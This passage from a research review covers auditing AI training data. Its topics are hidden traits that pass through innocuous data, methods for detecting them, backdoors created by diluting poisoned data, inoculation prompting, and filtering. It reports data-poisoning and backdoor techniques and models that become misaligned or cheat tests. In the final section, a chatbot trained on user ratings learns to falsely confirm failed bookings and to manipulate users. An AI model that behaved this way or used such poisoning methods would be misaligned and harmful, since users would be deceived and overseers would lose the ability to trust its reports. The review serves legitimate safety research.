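The trait may still be in the data, even though these results seem to suggest that it arises only when the student trains on the data. Hadley and Gultepe tried to audit the data before training, and their result also seems to support that reading. They fed the numbers to the model from which both teacher and student came, and compared its activations with those for numbers from a teacher without a favourite animal. They found no trace of the animal. Wang, Xu and colleagues had some success in forecasting such preferences from activations, but with a different model and method.

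Gradients did somewhat better. When Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher its preference by adding a direction to its activations, the gradients on the numbers it produced pointed slightly along that direction. The trace was clear in Gemma, weaker in Llama, and absent from both when the preference came from a prompt. Even in Gemma, the researchers could recognise it only because they already had the directions for comparison.

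Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that the trace is there even for prompted teachers. Instead of looking for signs of an animal, they search for the system prompt that makes the data most probable. For a prompt *s*, they measure the model's average loss on the data:

loss(*s*) = average of −log *p*(answer | question, *s*)

If the teacher wrote the answers with a certain prompt, that prompt should give the lowest loss, because no other distribution fits a large random sample better, on average, than the one that produced it. Suppose a teacher has to write either 7 or 8, and its prompt changes the odds slightly. The last column shows the average loss, using natural logarithms, on numbers from a teacher with the cat prompt.

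| System prompt | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cats | 60% | 40% | 0.673 |
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| Loves dogs | 30% | 70% | 0.865 |

The cat prompt raises the log-probability of the data by only 0.02 per number, which nobody could detect in a single list. Over 10,000 numbers, however, the difference adds up to about 200, so the data is *e*²⁰⁰ times as probable with the cat prompt as without one. A person could count the sevens and notice that there are too many, but could learn that the excess is linked to cats only from the model's own response to the prompt.

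Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, begins with 128 adjustable lists of numbers that take the place of the words in a system prompt. Ordinary training adjusts them to make the data as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The result works as a prompt but isn't made of words, so SALVE prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt as text. Because the answer is often generic, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates 64 candidates, measures their loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

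The researchers tested SALVE on numbers that Qwen2.5-7B had written when prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, running it five times for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One recovered prompt began by describing an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". The model named the animal 88% of the time with the recovered prompts, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 5% with Qwen's default prompt.

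An earlier method that also asks the model to put a trained prompt into words succeeded in 7 of 20 runs. Seven other search methods or variants never named the animal. In one of these, GPT-5.4-mini read examples, proposed prompts and received a score for each. It proposed sensible instructions for solving number puzzles, but they fit the data no better than using no prompt. So a capable reader failed even with feedback from the right model, while that model's gradients led to the answer.

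Hu and colleagues then ran SALVE with three more models, including Llama 3.1 8B, each on numbers that the model itself had written. SALVE recovered the animal about as reliably whether or not training on the numbers had changed the student. The Llama students had hardly changed, even though the trait was recoverable from their datasets, so the researchers suspected that the usual way of training a student had kept them from picking it up.

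To test this, they made training more like learning a new system prompt. In one version, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, in both training and testing, to give the model more places to store an instruction. In another, they trained only the table that turns each token into the numbers a model works with. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and made it appear in the Llama models. Someone who approved the data because a student trained in the usual way showed no effect would have been wrong about a student trained differently.

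These results suggest that the trait is in the data, because the teacher's prompt leaves a statistical trace there before anyone trains a student. Detecting the trace requires a suitable model, which in the number experiments was always the model that wrote the data. A different model would probably fail, since Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's directions for animals and emotions made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

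An auditor might therefore be able to work without the target model if a record shows which model wrote the data. The auditor would need that model's weights, because SALVE relies on gradients. For example, Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download, wrote many of the preferred answers in OLMo 3's preference data. Hu and colleagues have not tried SALVE on data like this, where any trait would be unintended and no single prompt would describe it.

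Their other tests suggest it would be harder. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a direction added to its activations. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected a more general one, apparently because it fitted the data better. SALVE also named the animal less often as the researchers diluted the animal lovers' numbers with unbiased ones. It generally began to fail at about the point where the data stopped changing the student, which is reassuring if dilution always makes data safer.

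Adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset can strengthen its effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built datasets that had little effect alone but created a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger, when mixed with clean examples that lacked the trigger. One of their demonstrations used subliminal learning. The clean examples apparently taught the student model to connect the behaviour with the trigger instead of with the task. An auditor who tested the two parts of such a mixture separately could approve both, even though training on them together creates the backdoor.

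### Hidden traits in preference data

A trait can also pass through the choice between texts that have nothing wrong with them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased Qwen2.5-7B write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, picked the best and worst lists. Training the first copy on these pairs increased its preference for the animal, and training it with the labels swapped reduced that preference. The biased model wrote none of the lists, so the trait was in the labels alone. The effect was fairly clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

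The same can happen in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and a judge's scores determine which become more likely. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's preference reached the model through its scores. It found no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. Because the model writes new answers as it trains, there may be no fixed dataset to audit beforehand.

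Ordinary preference data can also carry hidden traits, and these can affect models from more than one family. In 2026 Aden-Ali and colleagues used a language model's probabilities to select the existing preference pairs whose labels agreed most strongly with a chosen instruction. To a reader, the selected pairs seemed unrelated to the instruction, but models trained on them began to follow it. Hu and colleagues repeated this with instructions to be sycophantic or to be an evil AI that wants people to suffer. They used a small OLMo 2 model to select pairs from a public collection, then trained that model and four others, from the Llama, OLMo 3, Qwen and Rnj families. Depending on the instruction, all five became more sycophantic or more misaligned than the same models before training or after training on random pairs.

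It is not fully clear why these traits cross between model families when a love of owls usually doesn't. Preference pairs contain real sentences, and different models may respond similarly to faint differences in tone or content that a reader would overlook. If so, this hidden data is closer to ordinary text than lists of numbers are, and stand-in models should work better on it. In a separate 2026 study, Draganov and colleagues found that covert sentiment can pass between model families and survive the data-level defences they tested.

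However, selection does not work on all preference data. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied sycophancy in OLMo 3 and found that subsets chosen in this way made models more sycophantic when they came from the collection that Hu and colleagues used. They found no meaningful increase when the subsets came from data that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, as OLMo 3's own training data does.

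Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times with each of the five models to look for the hidden instructions. A language model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change behaviour, and a second model judged whether any guess was right. The score was the share of ten such attempts that succeeded. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs scored highly. Prompts from random pairs nearly always scored close to zero, which suggests that the high scores were not just vague prompts succeeding by luck because they had five guesses.

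Results varied between individual runs. On the sycophancy data, one OLMo 3 run produced a prompt with a promise only to compliment the user and a warning about carbohydrates, and it scored 1.0. A Llama run produced a prompt about a friend with a film to recommend and scored 0.1, and a Qwen run produced a prompt for a playful tone and scored 0. On the misalignment data, a Qwen run produced a description of an entity that spreads misery and scored 1.0, while a Llama run scored 0.3. A harmless-sounding prompt from a single run would therefore be poor evidence that the data was safe. An auditor would need several runs, preferably with more than one model, and would have to investigate further if even one prompt was alarming.

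### Finding a trait in the weights

SALVE is used to look for a hidden trait before training, while Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for one afterwards, in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. Their method, STIFLE, described in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, is meant for a developer who suspects that a teacher model has passed on a trait but doesn't know which one.

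STIFLE needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each one and records how the weights change. Each change mixes the skills for that task with whatever the teacher passes on in all its outputs. The researchers assume that the skills vary between tasks while the hidden trait stays nearly the same. They therefore look for the direction in which the changes agree most closely:

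estimated trait direction ∝ *S*⁻¹ × average change

*S* is a table of how much the changes vary from task to task, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the directions in which they vary most. Suppose one weight carries the trait and another a skill. Over three tasks, the trait weight changes by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and the skill weight by 1, 7 and 7. The skill weight has the larger average change, 5 compared with 1, but its variance is 8, compared with about 0.0067 for the trait weight. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the estimate lies almost entirely along the trait weight.

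Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of colours and minerals, maths reasoning and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model they had trained on the tenth. When they removed a suitable amount, the animal preference disappeared and the model did its task as well as before. When they pushed the weights a long way along the same line, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, which revealed the trait without anyone having to test for it by name.

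The evidence so far covers only animal preferences in one model, and the teacher had the same prompt in every task, which makes the trait unusually consistent. STIFLE also returns a direction whether or not there is a hidden trait, so the developer still has to find out what the direction does. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait by comparing a single student's weight change with directions for words in the base model. This method requires no access to the data, but like STIFLE it needs a trained student.

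## How context and training method change what a text teaches

In the experiments on hidden traits, the system prompt could determine whether a student named the wolf almost every time or almost never. Context also matters for data that anyone can read. Jan Betley and colleagues' 2025 study of insecure code included a control dataset that paired the same code with different requests. In the main dataset, users asked for help with ordinary programming tasks and got code with security holes and no warning. In the control, users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming.

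*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o trained on the main dataset gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the wording of the questions resembled a coding task. In new tests of the control, GPT-4o models trained on the control data gave misaligned answers at most about 0.4% of the time, even when the questions resembled that data.

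Betley and colleagues suggested that the request changes what the answer implies about the assistant. An assistant that slips security holes into a user's program seems malicious, but one that supplies them to a teacher who asked for them doesn't. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the control still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the main dataset.

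An auditor who scored only the answers would have to give both datasets the same verdict, but could easily avoid this mistake by also reading the requests. However, the requests didn't prevent misalignment equally well in every model. GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as class material. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case.

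### Inoculation prompting

If a request can change what an answer teaches, a developer can add one on purpose. In inoculation prompting, the developer edits the training data to include an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, trains on the original answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, presented the method at the same time in October 2025.

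In one of their simplest experiments, Tan and colleagues took maths problems and wrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on these answers, each with a different system prompt, then tested all three with a prompt asking for a helpful, concise assistant. The table lists how often each copy showed one trait without the other.

| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
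|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The first copy learned both traits together. The second usually wrote in English capitals, although none of its training answers were in English, and the third wrote ordinary Spanish. The effect was weaker when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers; the second copy then used English capitals only 35% of the time. Even so, the copies learned nearly opposite things from the same answers, and an auditor who read only those answers could not have told the three datasets apart.

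The method also works on traits that auditors look for. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes a correct solution to a maths problem and the chatbot praises the user and confirms it. Every confirmation was accurate, but because the user was always right, the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Adding a note to each training prompt that the solution was correct made the model less sycophantic. They also trained a model on rude but persuasive replies from Reddit. Asking for a mean reply during training made its later replies less toxic. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and the company has begun using it to train Claude.

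### Why asking for a trait can stop it spreading

Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising. A model changes less when it already expects the answer. If *p* is the probability it gives to the correct token, training pushes up that token's score, from which the model calculates the probability, in proportion to:

1 − *p*

Suppose a model is trained on Spanish answers written in capitals, and it gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 1% after an ordinary prompt and 90% after a prompt that asks for Spanish. The training pressure toward that word, measured as one minus its probability, falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so the Spanish prompt removes about nine-tenths of the pressure to switch to Spanish. The prompt doesn't make capitals more likely, so the pressure to use them remains. The model also learns what remains of the Spanish habit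 with the prompt present, and may associate the habit with the prompt.

If this is right, the prompts that bring out a trait most strongly before training should inoculate best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four sets of experiments. In a fifth set, which fits the explanation less well, they trained a Qwen 2 model on programs that cheat by passing only the test shown in the prompt. Before training, the model never cheated even when instructed to, yet including the same instructions in the training prompts reduced the cheating it learned. The instructions may have made cheating more probable without making it common enough to observe.

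Tan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt's effect depends on what the model has already learned. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the system prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards the model still spoke Spanish as Bob, so the German had not spread. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. An auditor could have read the prompt in the dataset but couldn't have predicted its effect without knowing what the model had already learned.

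Small changes in wording can matter as well. Prompts that called the assistant "malicious" nearly eliminated misalignment from insecure code, while "You are evil" was much less effective. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". An auditor who found such a prompt in a dataset could tell what it was for, but would probably need an experiment to find out whether it worked.

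A model can also associate harmless text with bad character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data reduced the misalignment, although nothing in the answers was malicious. The researchers suggest that the model had associated the odd tastes with malice, and that the prompt accounted for the malice.

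For inoculation to work, the developer has to know which trait to ask for, and the model has to be able to show it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to inoculate a safety-trained model against hate speech. The model refused to produce any when prompted, and inoculation did not stop it from learning hate speech from the data.

### Traits that return with a cue

An inoculated model may keep the unwanted trait and show it only in certain contexts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

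Some of this increase could come from models following the prompt's instruction to be malicious. But Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", also brought out misalignment in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with inoculation prompts. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

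They also trained GPT-4.1 models on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this, but using that prompt in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back in some models. With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer test prompts triggered the behaviour, so the result may not be typical.

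Reading the prompts gives only a rough idea of which ones will bring a trait back. Kwon and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, a test prompt's similarity in meaning to the training prompt had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the misalignment the test prompt caused. For similarity between the activations the prompts produced, the correlation was 0.89. When the unwanted trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were −0.24 for meaning and 0.90 for activations. But the activations came from the trained model, so this method can only be used after training.

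Other forms of inoculation have the same weakness to different degrees. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage of training and reports that a cue from the training prompts raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a variant leaked less of the unwanted trait than the ordinary method in all 36 comparisons, though three of the differences could be due to chance.

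The trait can also depend on a cue when a developer mixes bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary, helpful conversation. Without a system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. Someone who had never seen the training data would be unlikely to try that test. An auditor who has read the data can at least list its distinctive subjects and formats so that the developer can test the trained model with them.

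What a text teaches can even depend on whether the model being trained wrote it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for such answers. When they tested it with that prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. In the reverse experiment, which trained Qwen3-32B, the rates were almost identical (12.0% and 12.1%), although a stricter selection of answers produced a gap there too.

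### Changing the method but not the data

A developer can also change what a dataset teaches without editing it. Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with a small add-on to the model's weights. They use other data to train the add-on to produce the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model, keep it fixed while the model trains on the main dataset, and remove it afterwards.

In one test, the dataset contained French answers written in a cipher, and the researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. With ordinary training, the model slowly began to learn the cipher. With the add-on, it learned to write plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unciphered French words. An auditor with only the dataset would not know whether the developer planned to use an add-on.

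Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, changed something more basic, which is what the model learns to match. They made teacher models misaligned by training them on narrow sets of bad answers, such as medical advice. The students began as copies of the original, aligned model and learned from a teacher on 240 harmless prompts, in one of three ways:

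- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote.
- In off-policy distillation, it reads the teacher's answers and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers, and the teacher grades each token by how probable the teacher finds it.

For the first two methods, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove any misaligned answers before training. The table shows how often each model then gave misaligned answers, averaged over 12 kinds of test prompt.

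| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 52.1% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Off-policy distillation | 39.9% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 41.2% | 38.9% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation is especially awkward for an audit, because the answers don't exist until training begins. For each token the student writes, the method tries to reduce this quantity:

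log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student writes "consider", a word it gives a probability of 40% and the teacher gives 60%. The natural log of the student's probability divided by the teacher's is −0.41, and training makes the word more likely. If the student writes "ask", which it gives 30% and the teacher gives 10%, the result is 1.10, and training makes the word less likely. Both words are harmless, but each adjustment brings the student closer to a misaligned teacher.

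Askin and colleagues tested whether the students were instead learning from their own occasional harmful answers. They had Gemini check every answer during training and discard any that were not clearly aligned and coherent, which removed 15% to 20% of them. The filter made little difference. Llama students were misaligned 39.6% of the time with it and 39.3% without it, compared with 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo. An auditor could have approved every answer the students learned from and still missed the cause. The teacher and student always started from the same model, which is when hidden traits pass most easily, so the results may not hold for unrelated models.

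The reverse experiment is even stronger evidence against the idea that harm belongs to the text. The researchers took misaligned students and retrained them on 800 of the harmful examples that had made them misaligned, this time using off-policy distillation from an aligned teacher. At each point in the harmful answers, the students learned what the aligned teacher would have written next. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen. A reader who correctly labelled every answer harmful would not have predicted this effect from the labels.

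The data still affected how much the students learned from a teacher. When the researchers replaced the 240 general prompts with maths problems, the misalignment that Llama students acquired through on-policy distillation fell from 67.2% to 24.5% on a smaller set of tests, even though the students trained on about six times as many answers. The original model scored 6.7% on those tests. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of the change and the data determines its size. This conclusion applies to distillation, where the teacher provides the target. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the answers are the target, so reading them is a better guide to the direction of the change.

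### What an audit report would have to specify

A system prompt saved with every example is part of the dataset, so an auditor can read it or train a stand-in model with it. If the developer adds the same prompt after the audit, it affects training in the same way, but the auditor never sees it. The same problem arises if the developer removes a prompt after the audit. Someone who bought the educational code dataset, kept only the code, and paired it with ordinary programming requests would have recreated the dataset that made GPT-4o misaligned.

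A report that simply calls a dataset safe implies that its training effect, *E*, is small for every model, training recipe and test. One counterexample is enough to make that false. The report can therefore leave out a condition only if changing it would not change the verdict. If *t* is the largest acceptable increase in bad behaviour, a defensible verdict has this form:

*E*(*D*, *M*, *R*, *B*) ≤ *t* for every *M*, *R* and *B* that the report names

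As before, *D* is the dataset, *M* the target model, *R* the recipe and *B* the measured behaviour. The experiments show what the report would have to specify.

| Condition | Evidence that it can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Prompts exactly as the model will read them in training | The same insecure code led to 20% misaligned answers from GPT-4o with ordinary requests and almost none with educational ones |
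| Other data in the same training run | A tenth of ordinary conversation hid GPT-4o's misalignment from standard questions |
| The model and its earlier training | The prompt about Alice worked only on a model that had learned who Alice was |
| What the model learns to match, and any teacher | Harmful examples that had misaligned Llama helped to repair it when an aligned teacher set the target |
| Anything attached during training and then removed | An add-on let a model learn French from ciphered text without reliably learning the cipher |
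| Prompts used in the tests | An inoculated Qwen model went from 1.2% to 48.1% misaligned answers |

A usable verdict might be that supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on a given file, with its prompts unchanged and no other data, raises misaligned answers by less than one percentage point on a listed set of questions. The auditor would also have to report the full training recipe and the system prompts used in the tests. Extending the verdict to Llama would require separate evidence, especially for advice about which examples to remove, since Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ between models.

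A data supplier can specify the prompts in the file but usually doesn't know how the developer will train on it, and the developer may not have decided yet. The supplier could still offer a verdict that holds only for specified prompts and a specified training method. A checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) would show whether the developer had altered the file, but not whether they had added a system prompt during training or used a different teacher model. In on-policy distillation, an auditor could inspect only the prompts and the teacher before training, because the student model would not yet have written the answers.

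## What happened when suspect data was removed

Auditors who find harmful examples in a dataset will usually advise removing them, and sometimes this works. Chen and colleagues planted sycophantic business advice in UltraChat, and their forecast-based filter reduced the resulting misalignment, while discarding a random half of the data did not help. In other experiments, removing data achieved little or made the model worse.

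Sometimes the label was wrong, so the filter discarded harmless text or kept harmful text. In other cases the label was right, but the removed text had also taught the model something useful. The harm can also come from something the filter never touches, such as the ratings that a model learns from. The effect of a filter has a formula much like the one for the training effect:

effect of filtering = *B*(*M* trained on *D* − *S* + *T*) − *B*(*M* trained on *D*)

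*S* is the set of examples the filter removes, and *T* is whatever the developer adds in their place, if anything. A content label describes only *S*.

### Toxicity filters in pretraining

Developers were filtering toxic text out of pretraining data long before anyone carefully measured the effects. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public datasets: C4, which consists of web pages, and the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources. For some of the models, they removed every document that the Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold.

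Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. The researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this did not make up for the removed documents. On every recognition test, the best model was the one trained on data filtered the opposite way, with the least toxic documents removed.

Toxicity filters also made the models slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. The table shows the average change compared with a model trained on all of C4.

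| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, lenient filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, moderate filter | 86% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, lenient filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the toxicity filters may have hurt performance only because they left less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the strict quality filter removed more than half of the corpus and the score still rose. The toxic documents also contained a lot of good writing. In C4, they were about two and a half times as long as the average document, and a classifier rated them higher in quality than the least toxic ones. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content and some of the highest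 quality scores, so a novel with a violent chapter may be correctly labeled toxic and still be very useful for training.

The quality filters also had a side effect, which was that the models wrote more toxic text. Removing the highest-quality documents increased toxic output too, so the quality score explains little of the effect and was measuring something other than harm. This result counts against an explanation an auditor might suspect, that the filters kept too many books and too few dull, polite web pages.

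Removing clean text can make a model more toxic. Wikipedia makes up about 2% of the Pile and is half as profane as the average document, yet the model trained without it scored about 4% higher for toxic output. Only one model was trained per condition, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. Removing books, about 7% of the Pile, lowered toxic output by 6% and recognition by a little over 1%.

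These results suggest that a filter's effects can be hard to predict from a description of the text. The lenient version of the quality filter improved the model's scores on academic and biomedical subjects by about 6%, even though the classifier gave low scores to academic and biomedical writing, and removing such writing would be expected to hurt the model there. These were the largest gains of any subject apart from a set of deliberately tricky questions. The filter also lowered the model's score on questions about books, although the classifier rated books highly.

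Average scores can also hide harm to particular groups. In 2021, groups led by Johannes Welbl and Albert Xu found that making language models less toxic made them worse at handling text by or about minority groups. Wrong labels probably account for part of this. Perspective flags some neutral text as toxic, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, and a filter that mistakes the mention of a group for an insult will remove ordinary writing about that group. If such text makes up only a small part of the test, the overall score would barely change.

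### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Few people now use a language model straight after pretraining, so most developers care how the model behaves after they have tried to make it safe. A model that recognises toxicity poorly might be harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a clean corpus, C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

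Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan data generally produced more toxic output, as any reader of the data would have predicted. The researchers then steered the models during text generation. They found the 30 places in the network where a simple classifier best separated toxic from harmless text, and shifted the activations there away from toxicity. With steering, toxic output fell as 4chan's share of the training data rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxic output rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on C4.

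The table compares the model trained without 4chan and the one trained with 10%. Toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, comes from Perspective's ratings of how the models continued statements about minority groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
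| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, and did much less damage to general ability. Strong steering almost eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity but badly damaged its general ability. A loss of 2.62 is equivalent to choosing the next token from among about 14 equally likely options, and a loss of 3.23 to choosing from among about 25.

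The benefit of the 4chan posts was large for steering and moderate for preference training, but after supervised fine-tuning the difference was less than two points. A developer who relies on that method would therefore have gained little from the posts.

Li and colleagues think the posts helped the model form a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the overlap between two directions as the absolute value of their cosine similarity, and define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for human anatomy, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also shifts them 8 units along the anatomy direction, and the model may handle a harmless subject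 less well. With an overlap of 0.3, the shift is only 3 units.

Some overlap is unavoidable. If a network represents *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, and *N* is larger than *M*, at least one pair must overlap by this much or more:

√( (*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) *M*) )

The researchers built a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was unusually high. As they added more examples of that group, its entanglement fell towards that of the other concepts. A corpus with almost no toxic text might likewise leave toxicity unusually entangled with more common subjects.

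The evidence from the language models is less direct. Classifiers that read the activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without it, and they reached high accuracy at more places in the network. This fits the explanation, but accuracy doesn't measure overlap. The 4chan models also saw more text in total, so extra or more varied text may account for some of the difference.

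The models were tiny by current standards and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens. Li and colleagues say that 10% toxic text worked best for their models, and that a developer would have to find the right share by experiment. Still, the labels in this case were correct, and the 4chan text did make the uncorrected model worse, but leaving it out made the model harder to correct.

A larger experiment from 2026 gives the idea some support. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, and on examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request. The safest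 models first received the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

But this doesn't replicate the 4chan result, because none of the models saw the harmful pages in their original form. The refusals are also a simpler explanation than a better understanding of harm, since reading many refusals shows a model what to do. If rewritten text gives the same benefit, a developer doesn't need to keep the raw posts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan posts in an attempt to remove the abuse and keep any useful knowledge.

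### Filtering what a model learns from its users

When a model learns from its own conversations, filtering changes the data it goes on to produce, which doesn't happen with a fixed corpus. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training the following spring. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations with users simulated by other language models, the simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the results.

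The experiments used four settings where bad behaviour might earn good ratings. The chatbot comforted people with personal problems, tried to make bookings with a tool that failed, advised people who were considering something harmful, and answered political questions. It had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging destructive habits, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme opinions. When comforting people with personal problems, it learned to behave badly even if only 2% of users rewarded this, and it treated the other 98% normally.

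The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict threshold. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. An example with invented ratings shows how this can happen. Suppose users give 2 out of 10 to an honest admission that the booking failed, 9 to a false confirmation, and 6 to a friendly suggestion to stay at home. Without a filter, training favours the false confirmation. If the judge removes every false confirmation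 but keeps the suggestion, training favours the suggestion. The judge was right to remove every conversation it removed, but the chatbot still learned to manipulate users in a way they are less likely to notice.

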